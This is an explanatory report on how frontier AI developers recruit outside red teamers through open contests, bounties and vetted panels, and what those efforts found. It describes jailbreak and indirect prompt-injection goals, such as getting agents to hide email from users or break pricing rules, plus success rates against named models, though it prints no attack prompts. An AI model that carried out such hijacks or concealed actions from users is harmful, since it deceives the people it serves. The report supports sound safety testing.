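# Open-call red teaming and vetted expert panels in the testing of frontier AI models

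## Two kinds of test and the range of people who run them

Red teaming means testing a system as an adversary would, to find its flaws before real adversaries do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified systems, and AI developers borrowed it from that field. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

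Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, now use red teaming to look for ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The areas where this seems possible are called frontier risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, serious cyberattack, and loss of control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming has narrowed. It began as a way to question a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it, whereas AI companies mostly use it to attack a model they have already built, so a tester with a chat window can find faults in the model but can't question the decision to build it.

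### Why developers use outsiders

AI companies have red teams on their own staff, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has also brought in outsiders since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four purposes for doing so. The first is to discover new risks. Testers of the speech feature of the model GPT-4o, for example, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. The second is to stress-test mitigations, the measures meant to keep a model from doing harm. Testers of DALL-E found a class of requests that got past its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. The third is to add domain expertise, as when scientists examined how well the o1 models could draft protocols for biological experiments.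 The fourth is to provide an independent assessment, which the public has more reason to trust because the assessors have less of a stake in the result.

The evidence consists of OpenAI's own examples, with no comparison of what outsiders and staff find in the same model. But the four purposes are useful for thinking about recruitment because they call for different people. Almost anyone with an unusual accent or an unusual use for the product might stumble on a new risk, while very few people can tell whether a protocol for a biological experiment would work.

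Testers' independence depends more on who pays them and who writes up the results than on what they know. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, takes no funding that is contingent on its findings and publishes its own reports. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable results. An individual who tests for a fee under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can be just as honest, but the public will hear about the work only if the developer chooses to describe it.

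### What a model can do and what its safeguards stop

A capability test measures what a model could help someone do if nothing stopped it, while a safeguard test checks whether someone can get round the model's protections. For example, a school might have an AI maths tutor with a rule that it may give hints but must never write out a full solution. To test the tutor's capability, the school switches the rule off, gives the tutor next month's exam paper and has a maths teacher mark the answers. To test the safeguard, the school leaves the rule on and invites pupils to try to talk the tutor into giving a full solution.

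The pupils who are best at getting a solution out of the tutor may be too weak at maths to tell whether it is correct. That hardly matters for the test, since the tutor broke its rule either way. The teacher could mark the solution in a few minutes but might never have got the tutor to give it. A teacher who got only refusals would learn nothing about what the tutor can do.

In the frontier risk domains, some testers are domain specialists, such as virologists or nuclear engineers, who have trained knowledge of the hazard itself. They judge whether an answer is right and whether it gives uplift, meaning that a person gets further towards a harmful goal with the model than without it. An accurate answer that any textbook contains may give none. Other testers have attack skill, the ability to make a model break its rules. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help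 its safeguards should refuse. A universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole set of forbidden questions, is more serious because whoever has it does not need to start again with each new request.

Some exercises involve only one kind of test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards engaged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), by contrast, offered a reward for a single prompt that would get answers to five set biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Success would show that the safeguards had failed, but not how much the answers would help an attacker.

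A developer needs both results before it can say much about risk. Firm safeguards may make a highly knowledgeable model safe to release, and a model that knows very little may be safe with hardly any. The worrying case is a capable model whose safeguards fail. Capability matters even while the safeguards work, because someone may later bypass them or the developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

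The two kinds of test call for different skills. Majumdar and colleagues assign the search for model vulnerabilities to technical teams and the evaluation of real-world impact to domain specialists. When OpenAI advertised for a biosafety red teaming specialist, it asked for broad and deep CBRN expertise and also required an adversarial mindset, which suggests that it does not assume people with the expertise also have the mindset. Some people have both, and each kind of test needs a little of the other skill. A virologist running a capability test has to get the best performance out of the model, and OpenAI gave SecureBio suggestions on how to do that with GPT-6.2 Astra. In a safeguard test, somebody has to judge whether the output was dangerous. If the organiser sets five questions in advance, it can decide beforehand what a dangerous answer would contain, and the person attacking the model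 need not know.

Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an output is. They also expect jailbreaks to take more effort as models become more robust.

### Which version of the model testers see

A capability test needs a safeguards-off model, a version with some or all protections removed that developers give only to selected testers, while a safeguard test needs the protections that real users will face. Ahmad and colleagues describe the versions available for testing at each stage of development. An early snapshot, taken before the developer adds any mitigations, gives a first view of what the model can do while there is still time to act on the findings. But such snapshots tend to be hard to use and less helpful than the finished model, so they can understate its abilities. The developer later adds refusals, which are part of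 the model's own behaviour, and then protections around the model, such as filters. Only the released product has every safeguard, including monitoring to catch misuse and the enforcement that follows. Testing the released product therefore shows how well the safeguards work most accurately, but it can happen only after the public has access to the model.

Developers have since eased this trade-off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of the same underlying model, including one with no biological safeguards, one with only the outer filters switched off, and others with the full protections of the public product. One team could therefore run both kinds of test before release. Bounty participants sometimes get early access too, though to safeguards rather than models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first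 ran an invite-only bounty on models it had already released, then opened a new one on a safeguard system it had not yet deployed. In a later round, it let participants attack an updated version of its CBRN safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Even well-connected testers can end up testing a version other than the one released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a commentary, complains that AISI could not properly test the final safeguard configuration of GPT-5.5. OpenAI replied that its own external campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That may well be true, but the public still has to rely on the developer's account, which independent assessment should make unnecessary.

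### From public contests to government teams

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) divides human red teaming into expert and public kinds. Expert red teamers are professionals skilled in attacks or in the underlying subject. Public red teamers are members of the general public. They need no adversarial training and may notice failures that experts overlook, for instance in other languages and cultures. A programme with an expert panel may therefore have recruited many skilled attackers but no subject specialists, such as virologists, or the reverse.

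"Open" and "vetted" are the ends of a range, and many programmes fall between them. An open call is recruitment that anyone may answer, though the organiser may not accept everyone. A vetted expert panel is a small group of testers whom the organiser has chosen for specialist knowledge and screened for trustworthiness, sometimes with government security clearance. OpenAI (2023) used an open call to fill something close to a panel when it invited experts around the world to apply to its Red Teaming Network and then picked the members. Bounties, which reward findings that meet published criteria, also mix the two. When OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, it excluded jailbreaks and directed people interested in biological risks to private campaigns. OpenAI (2026) now runs its biology bounty as a standing private programme that anyone may apply to but only accepted applicants may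 enter.

The main types of recruitment run roughly from the most open to the most closed:

| Type | Who may join | Model version they see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, a contest to attack a model, usually for prizes | Anyone who registers | The version the organiser puts up, with the safeguards under test switched on | Depends on the organiser's rules |
| Public bounty, such as OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Any researcher willing to accept the terms | Mostly released products | Depends on the programme's disclosure terms |
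| Open-application network, such as OpenAI's | Anyone may apply; the developer selects | New models or ones already in use, depending on the project | Their own separate research; project work stays under an NDA |
| Application-only bounty under an NDA, such as OpenAI's for biology | Applicants the developer accepts and testers it invites | A model with its safeguards on | Nothing the NDA covers: prompts, answers, findings and communications |
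| Commissioned specialist organisation, such as SecureBio | The organisation's own experts | Several versions, including safeguards-off models | Its own report, without hazardous detail or confidential business information |
| Government team, with clearances where the work requires them | Staff the government appoints | Released or unreleased models, in some tests with safeguards off | What the government decides to release, as with AISI's cyber results |

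Testers lower in the table generally get deeper access to the model. Governments may get deeper access still, as Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Freedom to publish does not increase in the same order. Individuals in the middle of the table, whom a developer has admitted one by one under an NDA, are the least free to speak. Specialist organisations see more of the model and still publish under their own names, sometimes with conclusions a developer may not welcome. For example, the security firm Irregular stated in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems.

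A single programme can also contain both kinds of test. OpenAI's outside campaign for its o1 models covered both resistance to jailbreaks and safe use in the natural sciences. Public bounties can cover a frontier risk domain too. Anthropic, for example, invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies.

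The two kinds of test should be compared by how many important problems they find, what risks they create, and who takes part. The total number of findings is not enough to judge them by, because many findings may be trivial. OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine, and a contest could collect thousands of those without finding one that would help a person build a weapon. The risk comes from information hazards, which are dangers that arise from the spread of true information. A successful tester may come away with a working jailbreak or a dangerous answer, and each additional tester is another person who might pass it on.

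A competition that thousands of people enter is more democratic than a panel of six virologists in the sense that more people take part, but the entrants attack a model under rules that someone else wrote. Ahmad and colleagues concede that developers need to do more than external red teaming to bring in the public's views on how models should behave.

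## How testers are recruited and admitted

To recruit outside testers for a frontier model, an organiser usually announces a programme, screens the applications, and has those it accepts sign an agreement, which often includes an NDA. The testers then usually go through onboarding, where they get an account on a testing platform and instructions for the task. Some organisers also choose which of their admitted testers will work on a particular model.

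Programmes can exclude people at different stages. Public competitions let nearly everyone in and remove rule-breakers afterwards, while OpenAI's Red Teaming Network selected people when they applied and again for each project.

### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI used to recruit outside experts for one campaign at a time, ahead of major releases. It created the network to have a standing group it could call on at any stage of a model's development. The 2023 call listed 26 fields of interest. Frontier risk domains such as chemistry, biology, physics and cybersecurity were a small part of the list, which also included anthropology, law, child safety and linguistics.

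OpenAI asked applicants for demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted members from many parts of the world and from underrepresented groups, and it valued fluency in more than one language. It did not require technical ability or experience with language models. Criteria like these should bring in domain specialists and people who notice unexpected risks, but would not reliably bring in people who can jailbreak a model, since none of them concerns attack skill. The call described the network as a community of trusted experts but did not explain how OpenAI would decide whom it could trust with hazardous information.

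OpenAI promised to pay members for the time they spent on projects, without stating a rate. The work came under an NDA, and some of it might stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI said that even five hours in a year would be valuable. It picked members for each project according to fit and planned to favour new perspectives in later campaigns. A member could therefore never test an unreleased model, and the size of the network would not show how many people had tested any one model.

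Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI said afterwards that it might open another round in the near future, but in November 2026 its page still carried a notice that applications were closed. The company has since opened other routes, but none serves the same purpose. It invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, as a complement to the network. OpenAI (2026) also announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, but the fellows pursue research and do not serve as a pool of testers. For a virologist who missed the 2023 deadline, the most obvious way in is now the biology bounty, which rewards jailbreaks rather than expert opinions.

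### OpenAI's biology bounties

The series began in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biological and chemical safety. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept those rewards and also required that the single prompt not trigger moderation.

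In the April 2026 round for GPT-5.5, OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five and no longer listed a separate prize for using several prompts. Five equally well-defended questions should be easier to clear with one prompt than ten, but OpenAI has not released the questions, so outsiders cannot compare the rounds. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the reward.

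| Model to attack | Applications | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 17 to 29 July 2025 | Ten | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | Ten | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Five | $25,000, then $50,000 from 9 July |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | Rolling, from 9 July 2026 | A set challenge; number not announced | $50,000 |

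In each of the first three rounds, OpenAI invited people on what it called a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers and reviewed applications from everyone else. In 2025, the application form asked for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. The 2026 programme asks for name, affiliation and experience. Accepted applicants need an existing ChatGPT account and must sign an NDA before OpenAI admits them to the bounty platform.

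Applications for the ChatGPT agent round closed on the day testing began, and those for the GPT-5 round closed the day before it began. OpenAI accepted people on a rolling basis, so it either decided on the last applicants within about a day or let them start late. This did not affect people already on the vetted list. The 2026 rounds are easier for newcomers because applicants OpenAI does not select for one cohort stay in consideration for the next. People who had applied for the GPT-5.5 bounty did not need to apply again for the standing programme.

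With rolling admission and a lasting pool of testers, the bounty has become somewhat like the 2023 network. But network members were paid for their time whatever they found, while bounty hunters are paid only for success, though OpenAI may choose to make smaller awards for partial success. A bounty hunter can therefore work for a month and earn nothing, a risk that is reasonable for a practised jailbreaker but not for a biologist who has never attacked a model.

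### The public bounties beside them

OpenAI is far more open about who may look for flaws in its software. In April 2023 it launched a security bounty with a top reward of $20,000, and asked researchers to report problems with the models' behaviour through a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company's reason was that such problems are not discrete bugs with a direct fix. OpenAI later raised the maximum reward to $100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

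OpenAI's top bug bounty payout rose again in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that a critical flaw in a core product can earn a base reward of up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and loyal contributors can bring the total to $172,000. The best software flaw can therefore earn more than three times the $50,000 offered for a universal biology jailbreak, though most flaws rated critical earn less than $50,000 before bonuses. These sums are not a reliable guide to how OpenAI ranks the dangers, because a security report usually lets engineers close one hole, whereas a jailbreak may expose a weakness that takes much longer to repair.

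OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 accepts some kinds of report that the company had excluded in 2023. For example, it accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack another user's AI agent and make it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to the technology reporter Quinn. The public programme still excludes jailbreaks, so somebody who finds a universal biology jailbreak but has no place in the private programme cannot claim the advertised $50,000.

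Software security also uses closed recruitment. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had chosen a security firm, Cathedral, to join its own staff in using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. Uninvited security researchers can still submit to the public bounty.

### Anthropic's invitations

Anthropic has also limited its model bounties to invited testers while letting people apply for an invitation. In August 2024, its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as CBRN and cybersecurity. Applications were due by 16 August, and Anthropic would contact successful applicants in the autumn. The company said it would start by invitation only so that it could refine its processes and give timely feedback, and that it planned to widen the programme later.

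Anthropic's bounty programme was still invite-only in May 2025. Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could enable CBRN misuse. It started with the previous year's participants and added new ones by application, again explaining that a closed group allowed it to respond to submissions promptly. The round ran until 18 May. On 22 May Anthropic announced that the participants would move to another invite-only bounty, on the new model Claude Opus 4, and it continued to accept applications.

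Both calls sought experienced security researchers or red teamers, or people who had shown they could find jailbreaks, and neither asked for knowledge of biology or chemistry. OpenAI's 2025 calls also invited people with experience in chemical and biological risk, but a group with only jailbreaking skills would still have met their criteria. Such skills are enough for a safeguard test with set questions, but the testers in a biology bounty are not necessarily experts in biology.

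Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a collection of documents about its safety practices, similarly describes the company's standing bounty programmes on HackerOne, both for models and for security flaws, as private. The rules of the security bounty are nevertheless public. The version of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks and gives an email address for reporting them instead. The policy doesn't require qualifications or a track record, but it excludes anyone who is on a sanctions list or lives in a country under US sanctions. Participants must obey the law and avoid harming Anthropic's systems or users. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith under these rules.

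Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a separate HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It was published on 30 June, when the US government lifted export controls on Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Claude Mythos 5. The government had imposed the controls on 12 June after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The announcement mentions no invitation, qualifying test or reward. Anthropic was also setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. An organiser that accepts reports from strangers needs people to read them, which lends some weight to Anthropic's explanation for keeping its other bounties small.

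### Gray Swan's public and private arenas

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, recruits both through open calls and for vetted panels, and has created a way for testers to move between the two. Its public platform, the Arena, opened in September 2024 and holds contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the largest so far, which began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it will come across during a task, such as a web page.

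Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has its guardrails on. The company also runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes with the guardrails off, and admits only vetted participants who have signed NDAs to them. Gray Swan doesn't need to know much about public contestants because they see only the guarded versions it has chosen to post. It relies on rules of conduct after entry. A human must direct each agent under test. If Gray Swan catches someone ignoring an agent that misbehaves, it bars them from that contest and later ones.

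People move from the public tier to paid private work by doing well. In June 2025, Gray Swan (2025) started weekly challenges called Proving Ground, partly to train people for such careers. It reported that it had already hired at least ten contractors, several full-time employees and some interns directly from Arena participants, and had paid red teamers more than $370,000. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* presents the challenges as a way to build a verified record that leads to paid engagements. The 2026 version of the Arena adds exercises for beginners, training certificates and a way for top performers to get invited to real testing work.

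Gray Swan promises in *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* to select its private teams on "demonstrated results, not resumes". The original Arena supports this approach, because its best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. That lawyer would have had very little to write on a form that asks for affiliation and a track record in red teaming. A contest finds such people without anyone having to guess where to look.

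A top leaderboard rank shows skill at attacking models, not knowledge of a hazard or the ability to keep a secret. Gray Swan says that it supplies red teamers who have relevant subject knowledge for high-risk fields, which suggests that it does not rely on contest results alone. However, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a piece of Gray Swan marketing, calls the Arena's top performers "subject-matter experts" without naming a subject, so it is unclear from that description how many of them could assess a laboratory protocol.

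The public tier is large, but estimates of its size vary. Fredrikson put the community at about 15,000, based on its Discord channel, while Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* reports more than 23,000 people. Neither figure is a count of participants in a given contest. Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to red team frontier models, because attacking an agent takes more technical preparation than fooling a chatbot did. He still thinks that an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, an open contest can train testers as well as find them.

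### What "open" means in biology

In biology, open calls at both Anthropic and OpenAI usually let anyone apply but admit only selected applicants. Cybersecurity has more programs with open admission, including Anthropic's route for Fable 5 jailbreaks and Gray Swan's contests on hijacking agents.

The danger of spreading hazardous information is an obvious reason for the difference, but Anthropic gave a different one, and OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounties gave none. If the group is small because the developer lacks staff to answer submissions, it could admit more people by hiring more reviewers, but that would not reduce the risk that a participant passes on a dangerous answer.

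The protection that closed admission gives also depends on whether the system being tested is already public. In Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 rounds, the safeguards were not yet public, so a rejected applicant could not attack them. OpenAI had already deployed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it invited people to jailbreak them, so a rejected applicant could still have tried from an ordinary account. In OpenAI's rounds, admission mainly controlled who saw the set questions and who could be paid.

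Developers publish very little about whom they admit. In its announcements, OpenAI does not give the number of applicants or the share it accepted in any of its biology rounds, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the application process is. It also does not explain how a person gets onto the vetted list, how much experience is enough, or whether anyone checks identities, references or criminal records. Anthropic did once report a group's size, with 183 active participants in the bounty on an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen for CBRN content. That count does not show how many were chemists or biologists, or which countries they came from.

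Anthropic has disclosed more about a related decision, which is who gets access to models without the classifiers' restrictions. It says that it vets these users by hand, checking whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how well they protect information. A bounty programme could publish similar criteria without helping an attacker. But the criteria suit institutions better than individuals, because a freelance jailbreaker may have no organisation to examine.

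Nationality may become another criterion for admission. The export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both in the United States and abroad. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The organiser of a worldwide contest would face the same problem under such an order, but an organiser that already knows its testers by name could check their documents and continue with those who qualify.

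## What open competitions and public bounties have found

Public contests have been good at showing that safeguards can fail. In two large competitions against AI agents, contestants got every model to break its rules. Anthropic's filters against questions about chemical weapons held up much better, but a team of two got past them within a week. A small number of contestants produced a disproportionate share of the successful attacks, nearly all of which were against targets the organiser chose beforehand.

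The contests have grown quickly. Gray Swan counted 631 participants and 100,000 jailbreak attempts in its first contest, which ran in September and October 2024 with 25 models and $40,000 in prizes. Fredrikson told Kahn that contestants often jailbroke open-source Chinese models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants usually succeeded within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and contestants now make far more attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's test results, lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages for a single contest in November 2026.

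### Anthropic's two tests of its classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers check what a user sends to a model and what the model writes back. Anthropic trains them on examples that Claude generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic first asked invited participants to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, about 16 hours each, without finding one.

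This was a good result for the filters, but some harmful answers may still have got through, because a jailbreak that worked on nine of the ten questions would not have counted as universal. A filter that nobody can beat is also much easier to build if it can block a lot of ordinary use, and the prototype refused too many harmless questions. It used a lot of computing power as well, and Anthropic conceded that such a system might not be practical to release.

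Anthropic then revised the classifiers. The new version increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Many of those prompts used attacks that already worked on other models. The test couldn't show whether a determined person would find a more effective attack.

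Anthropic ran a public demo from 3 to 10 February 2025 with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its results chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count apparently excludes anyone who tried but never passed it.

Nobody cleared all eight levels of the contest in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged the team's jailbreak universal. It called another borderline, partly because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer, which someone with no knowledge of chemistry might not have been able to do. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

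Anthropic started the demo without prizes. Two days in, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes. Anthropic then also rewarded the other two entrants who passed all eight levels, and paid $55,000 in total.

Only the open group succeeded, although the two groups put in similar numbers of hours. Any of three differences between the tests, rather than open recruitment, could explain this. The public demo used a different version of the filters, which blocked fewer harmless requests. It also had eight questions instead of ten, and its participants got instant grades on their answers.

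Anthropic names two ways the demo was easier than a real attack. The first is instant grading. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and counted it as harmful if the two shared enough detail. Contestants could use each result to adjust their next attempt. A real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to learn whether they worked, which is far slower and harder.

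The second is that Anthropic did not respond to the attacks, leaving the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same system. In a public product, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers once it understood the weakness. Four of the 339 participants needed most of a week to clear the demo, and such monitoring might have stopped some of them before they finished.

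Other differences made the demo harder than a real attack, though Anthropic does not discuss them. The contest lasted a week, while a real attacker can keep going for months. A real attacker may also need the answer to only one question, but the contest gave no prize for getting just one answer.

The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all gradings. Most contestants who met the problem resubmitted. Anthropic also regraded the work of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. This was sensible because, with only four winners, a single wrong grade could noticeably change the result. The 0.26% figure does not measure how often a chemist would have agreed with the grader.

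### Contests with many models and many targets

The contests against AI agents are much larger, and their results are less reassuring. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. AISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it, and the prizes totalled $171,800. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a rule that contestants had to make the agent break. In one, contestants had to get an agent that sells medicines to charge $350 for a vial of insulin, despite a legal limit of $35. Automated judges decided most cases, and AISI experts handled appeals that needed a closer look.

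A second competition dealt only with indirect prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that Gray Swan's October 2026 contest also uses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on three weeks of attacks for $40,000 in prizes. To succeed, a contestant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

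| Contest | Participants | Models | Attempts | Successes | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | About 3.4 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, results published in 2026 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2 |
| Hazard Hunt, 16 to 27 November 2026 | 4,508 | 26 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8 |

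The success rates in the last column are similar, but they are weak evidence of whether models are getting safer, because the contests had different models and targets and the organisers counted attempts differently. An attempt was a whole chat in the injection contest but a single message in Hazard Hunt.

Even for one contest, the success rate depends on the denominator. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions rather than attempts, which gives an average of 12.7% for the 2025 challenge. For the same challenge, Gray Swan gave a range of 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. A developer could make its model look safer by choosing the largest denominator, without saying anything false.

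The averages also combine very different rates for individual models. In the injection contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Hazard Hunt, the rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, so the gap there is unlikely to come from contestants concentrating on a few models.

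A model that resists almost every attack can still be unsafe, because an attacker who can try hundreds of times for free needs to succeed only once. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but contestants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its score.

Excluding staff and computing costs, the prize money came to less than $3 per success in the 2025 challenge and less than $5 in the injection contest. Anthropic paid the four winners of its demo an average of $13,750. The comparison is rough because clearing eight levels takes much more work than breaking one rule, but it gives some idea of how much rarer failures were in Anthropic's demo.

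Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes grew roughly in line with attempts. The growth did not slow towards the end, as it should have if contestants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. But this doesn't show that they kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and a contestant with one good method could reword it and use it in many scenarios. For several models, successes rose faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because a contestant was reusing an effective method. The total number of successes therefore depends heavily on how long the contest ran.

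NIST, the US standards agency, helped to analyse the data through its AI testing centre. It argues that contests better show how defences will hold up against real adversaries, who keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to a particular target. That seems right about the attackers, but the conditions in the injection contest favoured them. Contestants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly what action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters, and most of the models ran without their reasoning mode.

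Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They also judged each attack only once. When they later reran a selection of the successful attacks, many failed against the same model.

The rates also provide little evidence about safeguards in biology or chemistry, where developers rely heavily on separate filters, because the injection contest left such filters out. A model that one contestant in ten can trick into mishandling email may or may not have excellent protection against questions about nerve agents.

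### How few people do most of the breaking

In Hazard Hunt, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. In Anthropic's demo, about 1% of the counted participants cleared every level.

The 2025 agent challenge seems to have been even more lopsided at the top. Gray Swan profiled a contestant who made 924 unique breaks, tied for first place and came fourth on speed. If speed settled the tie, at least four people reached 924. If a unique break means one scenario on one model, these contestants probably beat all 44 scenarios on 21 of the 22 models, since 21 times 44 is 924. OpenAI's o3 joined the competition late, which may explain why the total was not higher.

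On that reading, any one of the four could have shown nearly every failure the contest could record. The almost 2,000 other contestants still added variety to the attacks, which is useful to a developer that wants to train a model against them. Gray Swan gave the contestant it profiled a job as a red team engineer, and it has hired other Arena participants too.

Dziemian and colleagues saw a similar pattern. They describe the contributions as following a Pareto distribution, in which a small share of people produces a large share of the output, and they warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. One person wrote every attack in the most widely reusable family, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each supplied all the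 attacks in one of the next three families, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

These families matter more than their size suggests. The four from single authors contain only 98 of the 8,648 successful attacks. But an attack that works almost unchanged in many settings is close to a universal jailbreak, and it points to a general weakness in how models handle instructions. If one of those four people had not taken part, the contest might have missed a whole family.

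The attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the strongest model, were the rarest and the most valuable. The organisers tried a sample of the successful attacks on other models, and the 44 in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A contestant who finds one attack that works on the strongest model may therefore contribute more than one who finds many that work on a weak model.

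Prize rules can exaggerate the concentration. The 2025 challenge paid partly for the total number of breaks, which gives anyone with a working method a reason to repeat it. Other organisers have tried to reward rarer finds. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest against an email assistant that gave bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few other teams had solved. The contest had a prize pool of only $10,000 but drew 621 people in 224 teams, who made 370,724 attempts. That is more than 1,600 attempts per team, so even modest prizes can attract a lot of effort.

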